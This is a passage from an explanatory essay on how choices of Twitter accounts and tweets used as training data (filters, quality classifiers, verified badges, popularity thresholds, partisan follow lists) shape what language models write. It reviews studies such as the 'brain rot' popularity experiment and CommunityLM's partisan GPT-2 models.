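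Pfeffer and colleagues estimate, in what they call an educated guess, that people had sent close to 3 trillion tweets by 2022 and that roughly two-thirds were no longer available. Two developers with identical user lists could therefore end up with different collections if one downloaded the posts a year later. The makers of TimeLMs mostly searched for old tweets, so they would have missed many that BERTweet's archive kept because it saved tweets as they were posted.

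### Filters

A filter multiplies each account's weight by the fraction of its posts that survive, and dividing by the new total makes the weights add up to 1 again. In the invented example, suppose a minimum-length rule removes 60% of the heavy posters' posts, because they often write short replies, and only 20% of the light posters'. Heavy posters would still supply 83% of the remaining text, and the share for A would fall only from 67% to 65%. A filter would have to be much more one-sided than this to offset such unequal posting.

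Filters can also remove some of a person's posts and keep others. A blocklist of offensive phrases might remove someone's angriest posts but keep their holiday photo captions. That person would still be in the collection, but would seem milder than in their full set of posts.

Language filters reduce the weight of people who write in more than one language. Someone who posts half in English and half in Spanish loses half their posts in an English-only collection, while someone who posts only in English loses none. Automatic language labels are also incomplete. On the day Pfeffer and colleagues recorded, Twitter could not identify a language for at least 1% of tweets.

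Removing duplicates reduces the weight of accounts that repeat themselves, such as spam bots, but it also hides how many people agree. If 500 people post the same slogan and the developer keeps one copy, the model learns from it as if one person had posted it. Retweets raise the same issue on a larger scale, since they made up 50.7% of the tweets that day. Dropping them removes about half the tweets, and accounts that mostly retweet lose the most. Among the busiest quarter of users Pew Research Center studied, only 14% of posts were original tweets.

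Bot filters mostly affect heavy posters. Pfeffer and colleagues found that accounts with over 1,000 tweets in the day were more likely to look automated, and Yang and colleagues found higher bot scores in their sample weighted by tweets. In the invented example, the TimeLMs rule of removing the busiest 1% of accounts would remove ten heavy posters and leave the share for A at 67%, because the other ninety still write most of the posts. The rule would have more effect on Twitter, where a smaller group writes most of the posts.

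### Quality classifiers

Some filters select people without using account names. To choose web pages for GPT-3, OpenAI used a *quality classifier*, a program that scores how closely a text resembles chosen examples of good writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, training it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from a random sample of the web. OpenWebText's pages were selected using Reddit users' votes, so those votes helped define quality even for pages never posted on Reddit.

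They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Each effect was modest (a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of about 1 percentage point), and together the characteristics they measured explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Still, a developer who set a cut-off would keep more writing from some places than from others without looking at where it came from.

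The classifier's scores were also a poor measure of accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored similarly. Style had a greater effect on the scores. Among student opinion pieces, doubling the length raised the score by about 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5.

Gururangan and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to social media. If the preferences for length and impersonal writing did carry over, most tweets would score badly, and those that were kept would come disproportionately from people who write posts like short news articles. Those people would then have more weight in the mixture formula, even if the original user list had been a perfect cross-section.

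### Balancing and repeated passes

A developer can also change the weights on purpose, most simply by capping the number of posts per account. In the invented example, a cap of 50 leaves 5,000 posts from the heavy posters and all 9,000 from the light posters, which lowers the share for A to 51%. A cap of 10 would make A's share of posts match its share of people exactly, but it would discard about 90% of the text.

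A developer can also change the groups' relative weights by showing the model some posts more often than others. Repeating the whole dataset leaves these weights unchanged. But if the developer makes ten passes over the light posters' text for every pass over the heavy posters', both groups supply the same number of training examples, and the share for A becomes 55%.

| Treatment of the invented collection | Heavy posters' examples | Light posters' examples | Share expressing A |
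|---|---|---|---|
| Use every post once | 90,000 | 9,000 | 67% |
| Remove the busiest 1% of accounts | 81,000 | 9,000 | 67% |
| Repeat light posters' posts ten times | 90,000 | 90,000 | 55% |
| Cap each account at 50 posts | 5,000 | 9,000 | 51% |
| Cap each account at 10 posts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 43% |

Researchers can set the mixture directly when they write or choose the examples themselves. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used eleven versions of a training collection for each pair of groups, with the share of examples that reflected the first group's opinion rising from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. This isolates the effect of the mixture, which comparing two existing user lists cannot do because real communities also differ in topics, slang and how much they write.

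None of these corrections makes a collection neutral. Weighting every account equally still gives a person with three accounts three times the weight of a person with one, and it gives no weight to people who read but never post.

### Where the formula stops predicting

Even if training worked perfectly and the model gave A a probability of 67%, the share of posts expressing A would still depend on the settings for generating text. At a temperature of 1, the program picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, so about 67% of posts would express A. Lower temperatures favour the more likely token. If the view depends on a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which raises A to about 80%. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so every post would express A. The same would happen with the capped collection,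 where A had only 51%, so the temperature setting can undo the effect of careful balancing.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) notes that limits on optimisation, data and what the model can represent keep training from reaching the ideal solution in practice. GPT-2 also starts from earlier training on web pages, so a short run on tweets may move it only part of the way towards the new mixture. How far it moves depends on the amount of text, the number of passes and the size of each adjustment, none of which appears in a list of accounts.

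The new posts also have less influence on replies to prompts that don't resemble them. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) points out that training on a collection doesn't directly constrain what the model does outside it. A model fine-tuned on party tweets might give a strongly partisan reply to a tweet about taxes and an ordinary one to a request for a recipe.

Chance has a larger effect in small datasets. In a random sample of 100 posts from the invented collection, the share for A would typically differ from 67% by about 5 percentage points. If the 100 posts came from only a few people, the error would usually be larger, because one person's posts tend to resemble each other.

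Small datasets also encourage memorisation. The formula is misleading here because, taken literally, it implies that a model that matched the collection perfectly could write only posts already in it. Aboulalaâ points out that under the exact distribution of any training corpus, a new passage has a probability of zero. A useful text generator has to match its training text imperfectly and apply what it learns in one context to similar ones. Repeated passes over a small collection make this harder. To reach 43% by repetition alone in the invented example, a developer would have to show the model each light poster's ten posts 90 times, and it might well start reproducing them word for word.

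Later tuning can change the output again. Instruction tuning adds examples with their own mixture of writers and opinions, and developers may also train a chatbot to decline political questions or present both sides. The experimenters who varied the opinion mixture in steps of ten points used base models in their main experiments to avoid the influence of earlier instruction tuning. Users of a commercial chatbot usually see only the finished product. A strong skew from the original posts might not appear when they ask direct questions, but could still appear when they ask for a tweet.

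## Selecting by verified status or popularity

Compiling a list of accounts by hand takes time, but developers can filter on markers that platforms already supply, such as a verified badge or a count of likes. A badge suggests that an account is authentic, which is why TweetBERT used celebrities' accounts, and many likes suggest that people thought a post was worth reading. Researchers have studied who held Twitter's badge, but for reasons that had little to do with language models. Other researchers have tested popularity more directly by training text generators on popular and ignored tweets and comparing the results.

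### Who held a badge in 2018

In 2018 Twitter chose which accounts to verify from those of public interest in fields such as journalism, politics and sport, and it kept the exact criteria secret. Its official @verified account followed every verified user, so the list was easy to get. Paul, Khattar and colleagues (2018), in *Elites Tweet?*, queried that account on July 18, 2018 and found 297,776 verified users, of whom 231,246 had set their profile language to English.

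Many of these accounts did not belong to individuals. The phrase "Official Twitter" appeared about 12,000 times in their profile descriptions. Journalists and news outlets were common, and the researchers concluded that being a prominent journalist at an English-language outlet was one of the surest ways to get a badge. The accounts also included rugby players, singer-songwriters, customer service desks and police accounts asking people to report crimes elsewhere. "Weather Alerts EN" appeared 847 times, which suggests a family of automated forecast accounts that a developer using the badge to exclude bots would have let in.

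Verified users were also closely connected. On average, each followed 343 others, and about 34% of the links between them ran both ways, compared with 22% in an earlier study of Twitter as a whole. A few links led from almost any verified account to almost any other. If a developer started with a handful of verified journalists and kept adding the verified accounts that those on the list followed, the list would eventually include nearly the whole group.

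### Telling verified and unverified accounts apart

A companion study, *What sets Verified Users apart?* (Paul, Khattar and colleagues, 2019), compared 231,235 English-speaking verified users with 175,930 unverified ones. It collected all the tweets these accounts posted between June 2017 and May 2018, a total of 494 million, or about 1,200 per account.

The researchers chose each unverified account to have a follower count within 2% of a verified account's, so fame alone cannot explain the differences between the two groups. This matching also made the comparison group unusually prominent, so the study probably understates how much verified users differ from ordinary Twitter users.

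The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which accounts had a badge. The best one had an AUC (area under the curve) of over 99%, meaning it would rank a random verified account above a random unverified one more than 99% of the time. The most useful predictors were the number of public lists that included the account (Twitter users can group accounts into lists for others to follow), a neutral emotional tone, and an authoritative style, as scored by a program that counts certain kinds of words.

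The 99% figure doesn't apply to a text generator, because the classifier used list memberships, follower counts and how quickly an account was growing, none of which is in the tweets a generator is trained on. When Paul and colleagues used only features of the tweets, such as parts of speech, sentiment, hashtags and links, the AUC was a little over 88%. With only the mix of topics, their best classifier was right about 88% of the time. The text alone therefore carries a good deal of information about who is verified, but these classifiers used a year of each person's tweets, and a single tweet would contain much less of that information.

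Verified users also covered more topics. Unverified users were over-represented among accounts that covered one to four topics, and verified users were more common among those that covered five to ten. The accounts that tweeted most about climate change were all verified, but verified users tended to avoid Middle Eastern geopolitics.

The researchers sorted all the accounts into eight clusters. The largest, with about 106,000 accounts, was almost entirely verified and scored very high on authoritative language. Another, with about 39,000 accounts, leaned towards verified users, and 93% of its content was retweets, so a filter that dropped retweets would remove nearly all of its text. A third, nearly all unverified, consisted of what the researchers call the "Twitter layman", who writes short tweets about personal experiences and uses a lot of verbs.

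The study doesn't settle whether Twitter verified accounts fairly. Conservatives in the United States and right-leaning users in India had accused the company of a liberal bias, and the researchers asked whether differences between accounts, rather than bias, could explain who got verified. But a classifier can predict a biased decision as accurately as a fair one. If people on one side of politics tended to write in a more neutral tone, for example, a preference for that side would look like a preference for neutral writing.

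### What a model trained on verified users would write

Paul and colleagues trained classifiers, not a text generator, so the effect on a model's output is an inference from how the two groups write.

By the mixture formula, a model trained only on verified users' tweets should produce more announcements and news and fewer remarks about daily life, in a flatter and more confident tone. It should also bring up different subjects. These differences would be easier to detect across a thousand generated tweets than in a single one. The model might also sound more reliable than it is, because it would have learned an authoritative style from people who often had some authority and could use it for anything.

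A researcher could use the matched accounts to test directly whether users' style carries over to a model. They would train two copies of the same base model on equal amounts of text, one from the verified users and the other from the unverified users with similar followings, and then run the content classifier on each model's output. If the classifier separated the two models' output about as well as it separated the users, the style would have carried over. The researcher would still need to cap the number of posts per account.

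### When X began selling the badge

All of this describes the badge in 2018, when Twitter awarded it, but X now sells it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found the blue tick deceptive. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), anyone can pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they are. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) adds that the Commission thought the paid badge increased people's exposure to scams, including impersonation.

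A filter that keeps only verified accounts therefore selects different people depending on when someone runs it. In 2018 it selected people whom Twitter considered notable, but under the paid system it selects people who are willing to buy a badge, possibly including the impersonators whom the old badge was meant to expose. Journalists who won't pay may drop out. The new group may not share the traits that Paul and colleagues found, and its tweets could easily be less neutral in tone.

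The date of the tweets doesn't show which badge a developer used to select them. Suppose someone downloads an archive of tweets from 2018 and selects the accounts that are verified today. The selection would include people who were unknown in 2018 and have since paid for verification. "Tweets from verified users, 2018" would fairly describe both this dataset and one built with the original badges, though the two might have few accounts in common.

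### Popular tweets and "brain rot"

A popularity rule usually selects individual posts, so it can keep one tweet from an account and reject the next. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how such a rule affects a text generator.

The researchers started with a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023, whose origin is uncertain, and defined a tweet's popularity as the total of its likes, retweets, replies and quotes. "Junk" tweets were shorter than 30 tokens, the median length, and had a popularity above 500, which only about 3% of tweets reach. Control tweets were longer than 100 tokens and had a popularity of zero. They used about 1.22 million tokens of each, which amounts to at least 40,000 junk tweets but at most about 12,000 control tweets.

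They continued pretraining four existing chat models on these tweets for three epochs, then instruction-tuned them on 5,000 examples. The comparison models got the same instruction tuning but no tweets. They then ran several standard tests on all the models. ARC-Challenge consists of grade-school science questions, which the models had to reason through step by step before answering. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and a higher score means the model's answers were more dangerous. Each cell in the table gives the scores with no tweets, after control tweets, and after junk tweets, in that order.

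| Model | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER overall | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 / 72.1 / 57.2 | 93.9 / 89.7 / 71.0 | 61.4 / 68.0 / 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 / 88.0 / 83.5 | 93.3 / 92.9 / 88.6 | 37.8 / 43.2 / 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 / 38.1 / 31.4 | 76.8 / 67.8 / 47.6 | 67.0 / 71.2 / 88.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 / 90.3 / 86.4 | 95.0 / 94.1 / 93.3 | 23.2 / 39.0 / 46.4 |

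In every row, the model scored worse after junk tweets than after control tweets, and that consistency is the best evidence in the paper. The size of the effect varies a lot, and the most striking numbers come from Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive model overall. Its reasoning score was 15 points lower after junk tweets than after control tweets, twice the average difference across the four models. On a RULER task that involves picking out the most common words in a long text, Llama scored 52.3 after junk tweets and 83.7 after control tweets, while Qwen3 4B scored over 99 after both.

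Training on the control tweets also lowered Llama's score on the common-words task, from 91.8 to 83.7. Comparing the junk-trained model with the original would therefore overstate the effect of the junk. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge after junk training, but the comparison includes no version trained on control tweets, so one can't tell how much of the loss comes from the junk.

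### Separating popularity from length

The junk tweets were short and popular, and the control tweets were long and unpopular, so the main comparison can't show which property mattered. Xing and colleagues therefore ran two more comparisons on Llama 3 8B, one selecting tweets only by length and the other only by popularity.

Popularity affected reasoning more than tweet length did. On ARC-Challenge, the model trained on popular tweets scored 54.1 and the one trained on ignored tweets scored 70.7, a difference of nearly 17 points, compared with 10 points between short and long tweets. Length had the larger effect on RULER, with a difference of 17 points compared with 14 for popularity. Length also had a much larger effect on AdvBench, where short tweets raised the risk score by 29 points relative to long ones and popular tweets raised it by only 6 relative to ignored ones.

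Popularity was a better indicator of the effect than length on the reasoning test but a worse one on the other two tests, although the paper's abstract calls it the better indicator.

Tweet length does not seem to explain the result of the popularity comparison. Tweets with a popularity above 500 make up 2.84% of the collection's tweets and 2.86% of its tokens, so their length is about average. Tweets with zero popularity make up 42.7% of the tweets but only 39.0% of the tokens, so the popular tweets are about 10% longer. If shortness caused the damage, the tweets with zero popularity should have been slightly more damaging than the popular ones.

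Something else about popular tweets must account for the lower reasoning score, but the researchers don't identify it. They ruled out limited vocabulary and duplication, since junk and control tweets were about equally varied in vocabulary and the junk contained fewer duplicates. Short popular tweets were angrier, more negative and more likely to use "I" or "me" than long tweets that were ignored, but that comparison again mixes length with popularity. Another possibility, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a popular tweet often makes sense only with its picture or because of who posted it. Thousands of people may like the words "we did it" from a footballer. A model trained only on the text would learn that it is normal to write a few words with no context.

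The control tweets were also unusual. About one in five was a near-duplicate of another, compared with 6% of the junk tweets. Long tweets that get no likes and are posted repeatedly sound a lot like advertising or automated notices. Ordinary conversation would be a more realistic alternative to viral tweets.

### Popular tweets compared with random ones

Developers considering a popularity filter are more likely to be choosing between viral tweets and a random sample than between viral tweets and long, ignored ones. The researchers also ran comparisons with random tweets and with C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. All the results are for Llama 3 8B, trained in the same way on the same amount of text.

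| Text used for continued pretraining | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER overall | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Random tweets caused much of the damage that the paper attributes to junk in its main comparison. They account for about three-quarters of the loss on RULER, nearly four-fifths of the increase in AdvBench risk and half of the loss in reasoning. Choosing short, popular tweets instead of random ones worsened reasoning by a further 10 points and the other two measures by 5 or 6 points each. These differences are a reasonable estimate of the selection rule's own effect on this model, and they are smaller than the figures in the main comparison.

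Web pages lowered the reasoning score as much as random tweets did, so part of the drop seems to come from training a finished chat model on any raw text. But web pages barely affected the RULER score, while random tweets lowered it by 17 points. Half of all tweets in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer, and a model trained on such short texts gets little practice at keeping track of long ones.

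The share of popular text in the training data also matters. When the researchers mixed junk with control tweets, 20% junk lowered Llama's reasoning score by less than a point. At 50% the loss was about 3 points, and most of the 15-point drop came at higher shares. Viral posts are rare in a natural sample, so a developer who takes everything from a platform would be well below these levels. The results are most relevant to developers who filter for popularity and train on little else.

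Training settings can outweigh the choice of tweets. The learning rate controls how far each step of training moves the model's parameters. With a rate ten times higher, the model trained on control tweets scored 40.3 on RULER, far below the 71.0 that the junk-trained model scored at the usual rate. With a rate ten times lower, the junk-trained model scored 87.6 and the control-trained model 91.9. Someone who knew exactly which tweets a developer had used, but not the learning rate, could not have predicted whether the score would drop slightly or sharply.

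### Safety and personality scores

The safety results change less steadily with the share of junk than the reasoning results do. Llama's AdvBench risk is 68.0 with no junk, 68.6 at 20% junk, 89.0 at 50%, 90.6 at 80% and 88.8 at 100%. The risk appears to jump somewhere between 20% and 50% rather than increase gradually.

Even that pattern is fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, control tweets could have a popularity of up to 500. The control-trained model scored 74.9 on reasoning and 84.4 on the common-words task, close to the current figures, but its AdvBench risk was 77.6. The mixture with only 20% junk had the highest risk of all, at 91.6, compared with 68.6 in the current version. Changing the rule for control tweets thus moved one safety score by 23 points, so a difference of 5 or 10 points between two mixtures on this test may mean very little.

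The researchers also gave the models a multiple-choice personality questionnaire and reported that junk tweets increased "dark traits". Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 before training on any tweets, 39.7 after control tweets and 75.7 after junk, so the control tweets alone raised it by more than 37 points. The other models hardly show the effect. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.3 after control tweets and 1.1 after junk, and Qwen3 4B scored 0.8 and 2.1. A generator trained on viral tweets might well write more callously, but these scores are weak evidence for it because they differ so much between similar models. Examining the tweets the models write would be a more direct test.

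### Skipped reasoning and attempts at repair

Much of Llama's decline on the science questions came from answering without written reasoning. The model trained on short, popular tweets got 501 of the 1,172 questions wrong, about 375 of them with no working. The model trained on tweets that were merely short got 402 wrong, about 120 of them with no working. When the test didn't call for written reasoning, the difference between junk and control training was under 5 points, compared with 15 when it did.

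The researchers call this "cognitive decline", which sounds more mysterious than it needs to. A model just trained on tens of thousands of one-line posts gives one-line answers, which are more often wrong. This leaves open whether the model kept its underlying ability to reason, and the researchers tried several ways to restore it.

They first showed the junk-trained model a critique of its answer and had it try again. When the model wrote the critiques itself, it made even more errors. When a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote them, the amount of skipped reasoning fell to roughly its original level after six rounds. But GPT-4o-mini's critiques also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so the improvement may partly come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge.

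Increasing the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000 helped most on RULER, where it cut the gap to the original model from 23 points to 9. The gap fell from 27 points to 17 on AdvBench, but only from 20 to 17 on reasoning. Further training on the control tweets helped less, perhaps because those tweets also lower the scores of an undamaged model.

Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised, which may be too strong. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of research on updating models, describes work showing that part of the loss after further training is "spurious forgetting", in which a model keeps its knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. Some of Llama's results fit this. Before any instruction tuning, the junk-trained model scored 51 points below the control-trained one on RULER, and a short round of tuning closed more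 than half of that gap. On ARC-Challenge without written reasoning, though, the gap grew slightly, from 5 points to 7, so spurious forgetting can't explain all of the damage. Meta presumably put far more into the original instruction tuning of Llama 3 than the 50,000 examples used in the repair, and a similar effort afterwards might have restored more.

The later paper *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports on six models that received further training on text published after their original training ended, and gives a "more optimistic picture" of continued pretraining than earlier research did. One reason it gives is that new web text inevitably overlaps with what a model has already seen. Training text made up only of viral tweets overlaps much less. The study didn't use tweets or select text by popularity, so it doesn't replicate or contradict the brain-rot experiment,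 but it suggests that the harm comes more from narrow or unusual text than from continued pretraining itself.

### Popular posts and popular accounts

GPT-2 was a capable model trained on web pages selected by Reddit votes, so popularity is not always a sign of junk. But the Reddit rule had a far lower threshold than the brain-rot measure, and it counted downvotes against a link. In the brain-rot measure, every reaction adds to a tweet's popularity, even a reply saying that the tweet is false.

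Adding up the reactions also hides differences between tweets with the same total. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that among tweets on X with equal engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the total for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility sources. Requiring a minimum number of replies would therefore favour credible sources, while requiring a minimum number of likes would probably favour less credible ones, yet a developer could describe either selection as "popular tweets".

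Xing and colleagues selected posts, so their results don't directly show what happens when a developer selects popular accounts. They acknowledge that a badly written tweet can spread because someone influential posted it. A threshold of 500 reactions therefore partly selects for accounts, since a celebrity can reach it with almost any post, while most people never will. It probably favours the sort of people who were verified in 2018, whose tweets drew more likes and retweets than average. But it includes only their successful tweets, along with the occasional viral joke from someone with 50 followers. Selecting the most-followed accounts would include everything they posted, even long threads and announcements that got few likes.

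Comparing each tweet's popularity with what is usual for its author could show whether the viral tweets lowered a model's scores because of what people choose to spread or because of who was posting. The cause would be what people spread if tweets that did unusually well for their author lowered the scores as much as the viral tweets did, and otherwise it would be who was posting.

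## Selecting by partisan follow networks

Twitter profiles have no field for party membership, so researchers who want to separate Democrats' tweets from Republicans' often infer party from the politicians each person follows. *COMMUNITYLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) sorted users into two groups this way and trained a copy of GPT-2 on each group's tweets. The Twitter Turing Test did something similar in 2020 but gave no explanation of its party lists. *COMMUNITYLM* published its selection rule and compared its models' output with a national survey, so an outsider can trace most of the path from the choice of accounts to the generated text.

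### Who counted as a partisan

Jiang and colleagues began with a feed of 10% of all tweets. They selected users who appeared to live in the United States and had posted at least ten original tweets before and after the 2020 presidential election, which left 1,074,650 accounts. They then checked which of 473 Democratic and 457 Republican politicians each account followed. They classified a user as a Democrat if the user followed at least six of the Democratic politicians and none of the Republicans, and as a Republican if the user followed at least two of the Republican politicians and none of the Democrats.

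This rule produced 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans. The other 76% of accounts were in neither group, including everyone who followed even one politician from each party. Someone who followed ten Republican senators and the Democratic governor of their own state would not count as a Republican. The researchers wanted committed partisans and probably found them, but the rule excluded people with mixed loyalties from the models' training data.

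The thresholds differ because Jiang and colleagues wanted the groups to match the balance of parties on Twitter. They cite Pew figures of 69% Democrats and 26% Republicans, a ratio of 2.65 to 1, and their rule gives 2.53 to 1. Under this rule, someone who followed three Republicans and no Democrats counted as a Republican, but someone who followed three Democrats and no Republicans counted as neither. People who follow six politicians are probably more interested in politics than people who follow two, so the Democratic list may contain more committed partisans. The paper gives no results for equal thresholds.

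The ratio didn't carry over into training, because the researchers used the same number of tweets from each side. After dropping tweets of fewer than ten tokens, they had 7,554,409 from Democrats and 4,759,441 from Republicans, and they randomly cut the Democratic collection to match. This reduced the average per Democrat on the list from 41 tweets to 26, while the average per Republican was 66. The Republican model was therefore trained on tweets from far fewer people, each with on average about two and a half times the weight of a Democrat in the other model. The paper mentions no cap on tweets per account, so by the mixture formula the busiest posters would also have had the most weight within each party.

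### Follow lists from 2022 and tweets from 2019

The tweets date from January 1, 2019 to April 10, 2020, but Jiang and colleagues didn't record whom people followed until February 2022, 22 to 37 months later. By then, some people will have changed their minds or followed politicians who weren't in office when the tweets were written.

Twitter had also suspended Donald Trump's account in January 2021 and had not restored it by February 2022, so nobody could be following it then. A person who had followed only Trump and one Republican senator in 2019 would have dropped below the threshold of two. The requirement that people still be tweeting after the election also removes anyone who had left Twitter or been suspended by then. Elmas found that the tweets that survived from 2020 leaned further left than the full set, largely because of suspensions, so the Republican list probably lost more people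 than the Democratic one.

The researchers stopped collecting tweets on April 10, the day the survey they wanted to predict began, so that later events wouldn't give the models an advantage. The cutoff excludes later text, but the party labels still depend on later information because they identify people who would be firm partisans two years on. If those people were already firmer partisans than average in 2019, the models would match the parties' survey answers slightly better than models trained on lists drawn up at the time.

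### Comparing the models with a survey

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for ten epochs on each party's tweets. They compared the two models' output with an American National Election Studies survey from April 2020, in which 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. For each of the 30 items, the researchers gave both models an opening such as "Joe Biden is the" and collected 1,000 completions from each model. A sentiment classifier from the TimeLMs family scored each completion as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers then checked whether the party whose model wrote more favourably about an item also rated it higher in the survey.

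The table gives the percentage of items each method got right. Where the researchers tried several prompts, it shows the best one.

| Method | Items right |
|---|---|
| Always answer "Democrats" | 70.0% |
| Search each side's tweets for full names | 86.7% |
| Search each side's tweets for surnames | 93.3% |
| Original GPT-2, prompted to speak as a partisan | 77.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie, prompted to speak as a partisan | 93.3% |
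| GPT-2 trained from scratch on each side's tweets | 90.7% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on each side's tweets | 97.3% |
| One GPT-2 fine-tuned on both sides' tweets, prompted to speak as a partisan | 53.3% |

The fine-tuned models got about 29 of the 30 items right, averaged over five runs. Surname search, which finds the tweets that mention someone and averages their sentiment, got 28 (93.3%). The difference depends on the prompt, and with the three other prompts the fine-tuned models scored between 84.7% and 96.0%. When the researchers used VADER, a simpler sentiment program that scores text from a list of words, the best fine-tuned result and surname search both scored 93.3%.

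Jiang and colleagues present the result as a success for the language models, which can indeed connect "Joe Biden" with "Biden" without anyone choosing keywords. But the score for surname search is more useful for predicting skew. Anyone who had the tweets could have predicted which model's output would be more favorable to 28 of the 30 people and groups without training anything. Someone with only the account names would have had to guess from the party labels.

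The models' results may match the search results partly because much of the models' output already existed as tweets. For the best prompt, 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's also appeared in the training data. Some may be phrases so short and common that they would match anyway, but ten passes over the same tweets is a lot, and Jiang and colleagues advise others to use fewer. They also advise against *greedy decoding*, which is equivalent to setting the temperature to zero. They report using it in one place and sampling at a temperature of 1 in another, so it isn't clear how much the decoding method contributed to the copying.

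### Direction and strength of opinion

The paper opens with the example phrase "Dr. Fauci is a", about Anthony Fauci, then a leading US government adviser on COVID-19. The Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" (10.4%). The Republican model's was "liar" (3.0%), followed by "joke" (2.7%) and "hero" (2.1%).

In the survey, Democrats gave Fauci an average of 67 and Republicans 58. The models are right that Democrats viewed him more favourably, but Republicans as a group still viewed him favourably, and the gap between the parties was one of the smallest in the survey. "Fauci" appears 1,219 times in the Republican tweets and 931 times in the Democratic ones, out of nearly 4.8 million tweets on each side. The completions therefore reflect what a fairly small number of people chose to say about him by early April 2020, and people who tweet about an official may well feel more strongly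 than people who answer a survey question about one.

The models were more clearly wrong about Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination. Both rated Yang highly, but surveyed Democrats gave Yang 49 out of 100, the lowest score of the ten Democratic politicians in the survey, and Republicans gave 29. Searching the tweets directly also put Yang first among Democrats and third among Republicans, so the difference from the survey was already in the tweets. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Twitter users liked Yang more than the public did. The 30-item test still counts Yang as correct if the Democratic model rates Yang more favourably than the Republican model does.

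He, Rao and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Reading Between the Tweets*. They grouped 135,000 Twitter users by the news outlets they linked to, which produced 20 sizeable communities, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on each. They then tested how well the models ranked the communities by their attitude to each of the same 30 items. The correlation was 0.40 to 0.45, depending on the prompt, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. When the models ranked the 30 items within a single community, the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.16.

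These scores may somewhat understate the models' performance, because nobody had surveyed the communities. He and colleagues instead estimated each community's true opinions by weighting the survey averages for liberals and conservatives by its share of liberal tweets. That estimate would be wrong for a community of, say, Republicans who disliked Trump. Still, the results suggest that getting the direction right for two carefully separated parties is easier than matching the opinions of individual communities.

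In He and colleagues' data, the largest community, whose favourite outlets included Fox News and Breitbart, had 29% of the users and wrote 47% of the tweets. A model trained on the whole collection without balancing would get nearly half its training text from that community.

### Mixing the two parties

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets together and prompted it to complete sentences beginning "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". It had the lowest score in the table, below both a baseline that always answered "Democrats" and the original GPT-2, which had not been trained on any of the tweets.

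The researchers suspect that the two sides' feelings about each person cancelled out. Another possible reason is that the training data didn't mark which side each tweet came from. People rarely begin a tweet by announcing their party, so ten epochs of training on tweets may have weakened any connection GPT-2 had made between the word "Democrat" at the start of a sentence and the opinions that follow. A developer who pools two partisan lists may therefore get a model that looks fairly neutral on average, but this experiment doesn't show whether its individual tweets would be moderate or whether some would favor one side and some the other.

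### "We are" and "They are"

A partisan model might also write differently about people in general, even when the prompt mentions no politician. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested this by having models finish sentences that began with "We are" or "They are", then classifying each sentence as positive, neutral or negative with the same sentiment classifier that Jiang and colleagues used.

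Hu and colleagues also used the CommunityLM tweets, which for them were a data dump. Their article describes the tweets only as previously collected posts from US Republicans and Democrats and cites the earlier paper, where a reader has to look to learn about the thresholds of six and two or the follow lists from 2022. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence about partisan tweets in general, since any oddity in the original lists would affect both.

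Hu and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models on each party's tweets, using four sizes each of GPT-2, BLOOM (an open multilingual model) and BLOOMZ (a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions). They trained for one epoch instead of ten, which should have reduced word-for-word copying. Before fine-tuning, a "We are" sentence was "86% more likely" to be positive than a "They are" sentence, and afterwards it was 361% more likely. A "They are" sentence was 83% more likely to be negative than a "We are" sentence before fine-tuning and 550% more likely afterwards.

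These percentages compare odds, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The paper's preprint, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023), lists the sentence counts for each model. Before any fine-tuning, the smallest GPT-2 wrote 482 positive sentences out of 1,000 beginning with "We are" and 271 out of 1,000 beginning with "They are". Positive sentences were thus 78% more common after "We are". But the odds of a positive sentence were 0.93 (482 to 518) after "We are" and 0.37 (271 to 729) after "They are", so the odds were 150% higher after "We are". The gap between the two percentages widens as positive sentences become more common.

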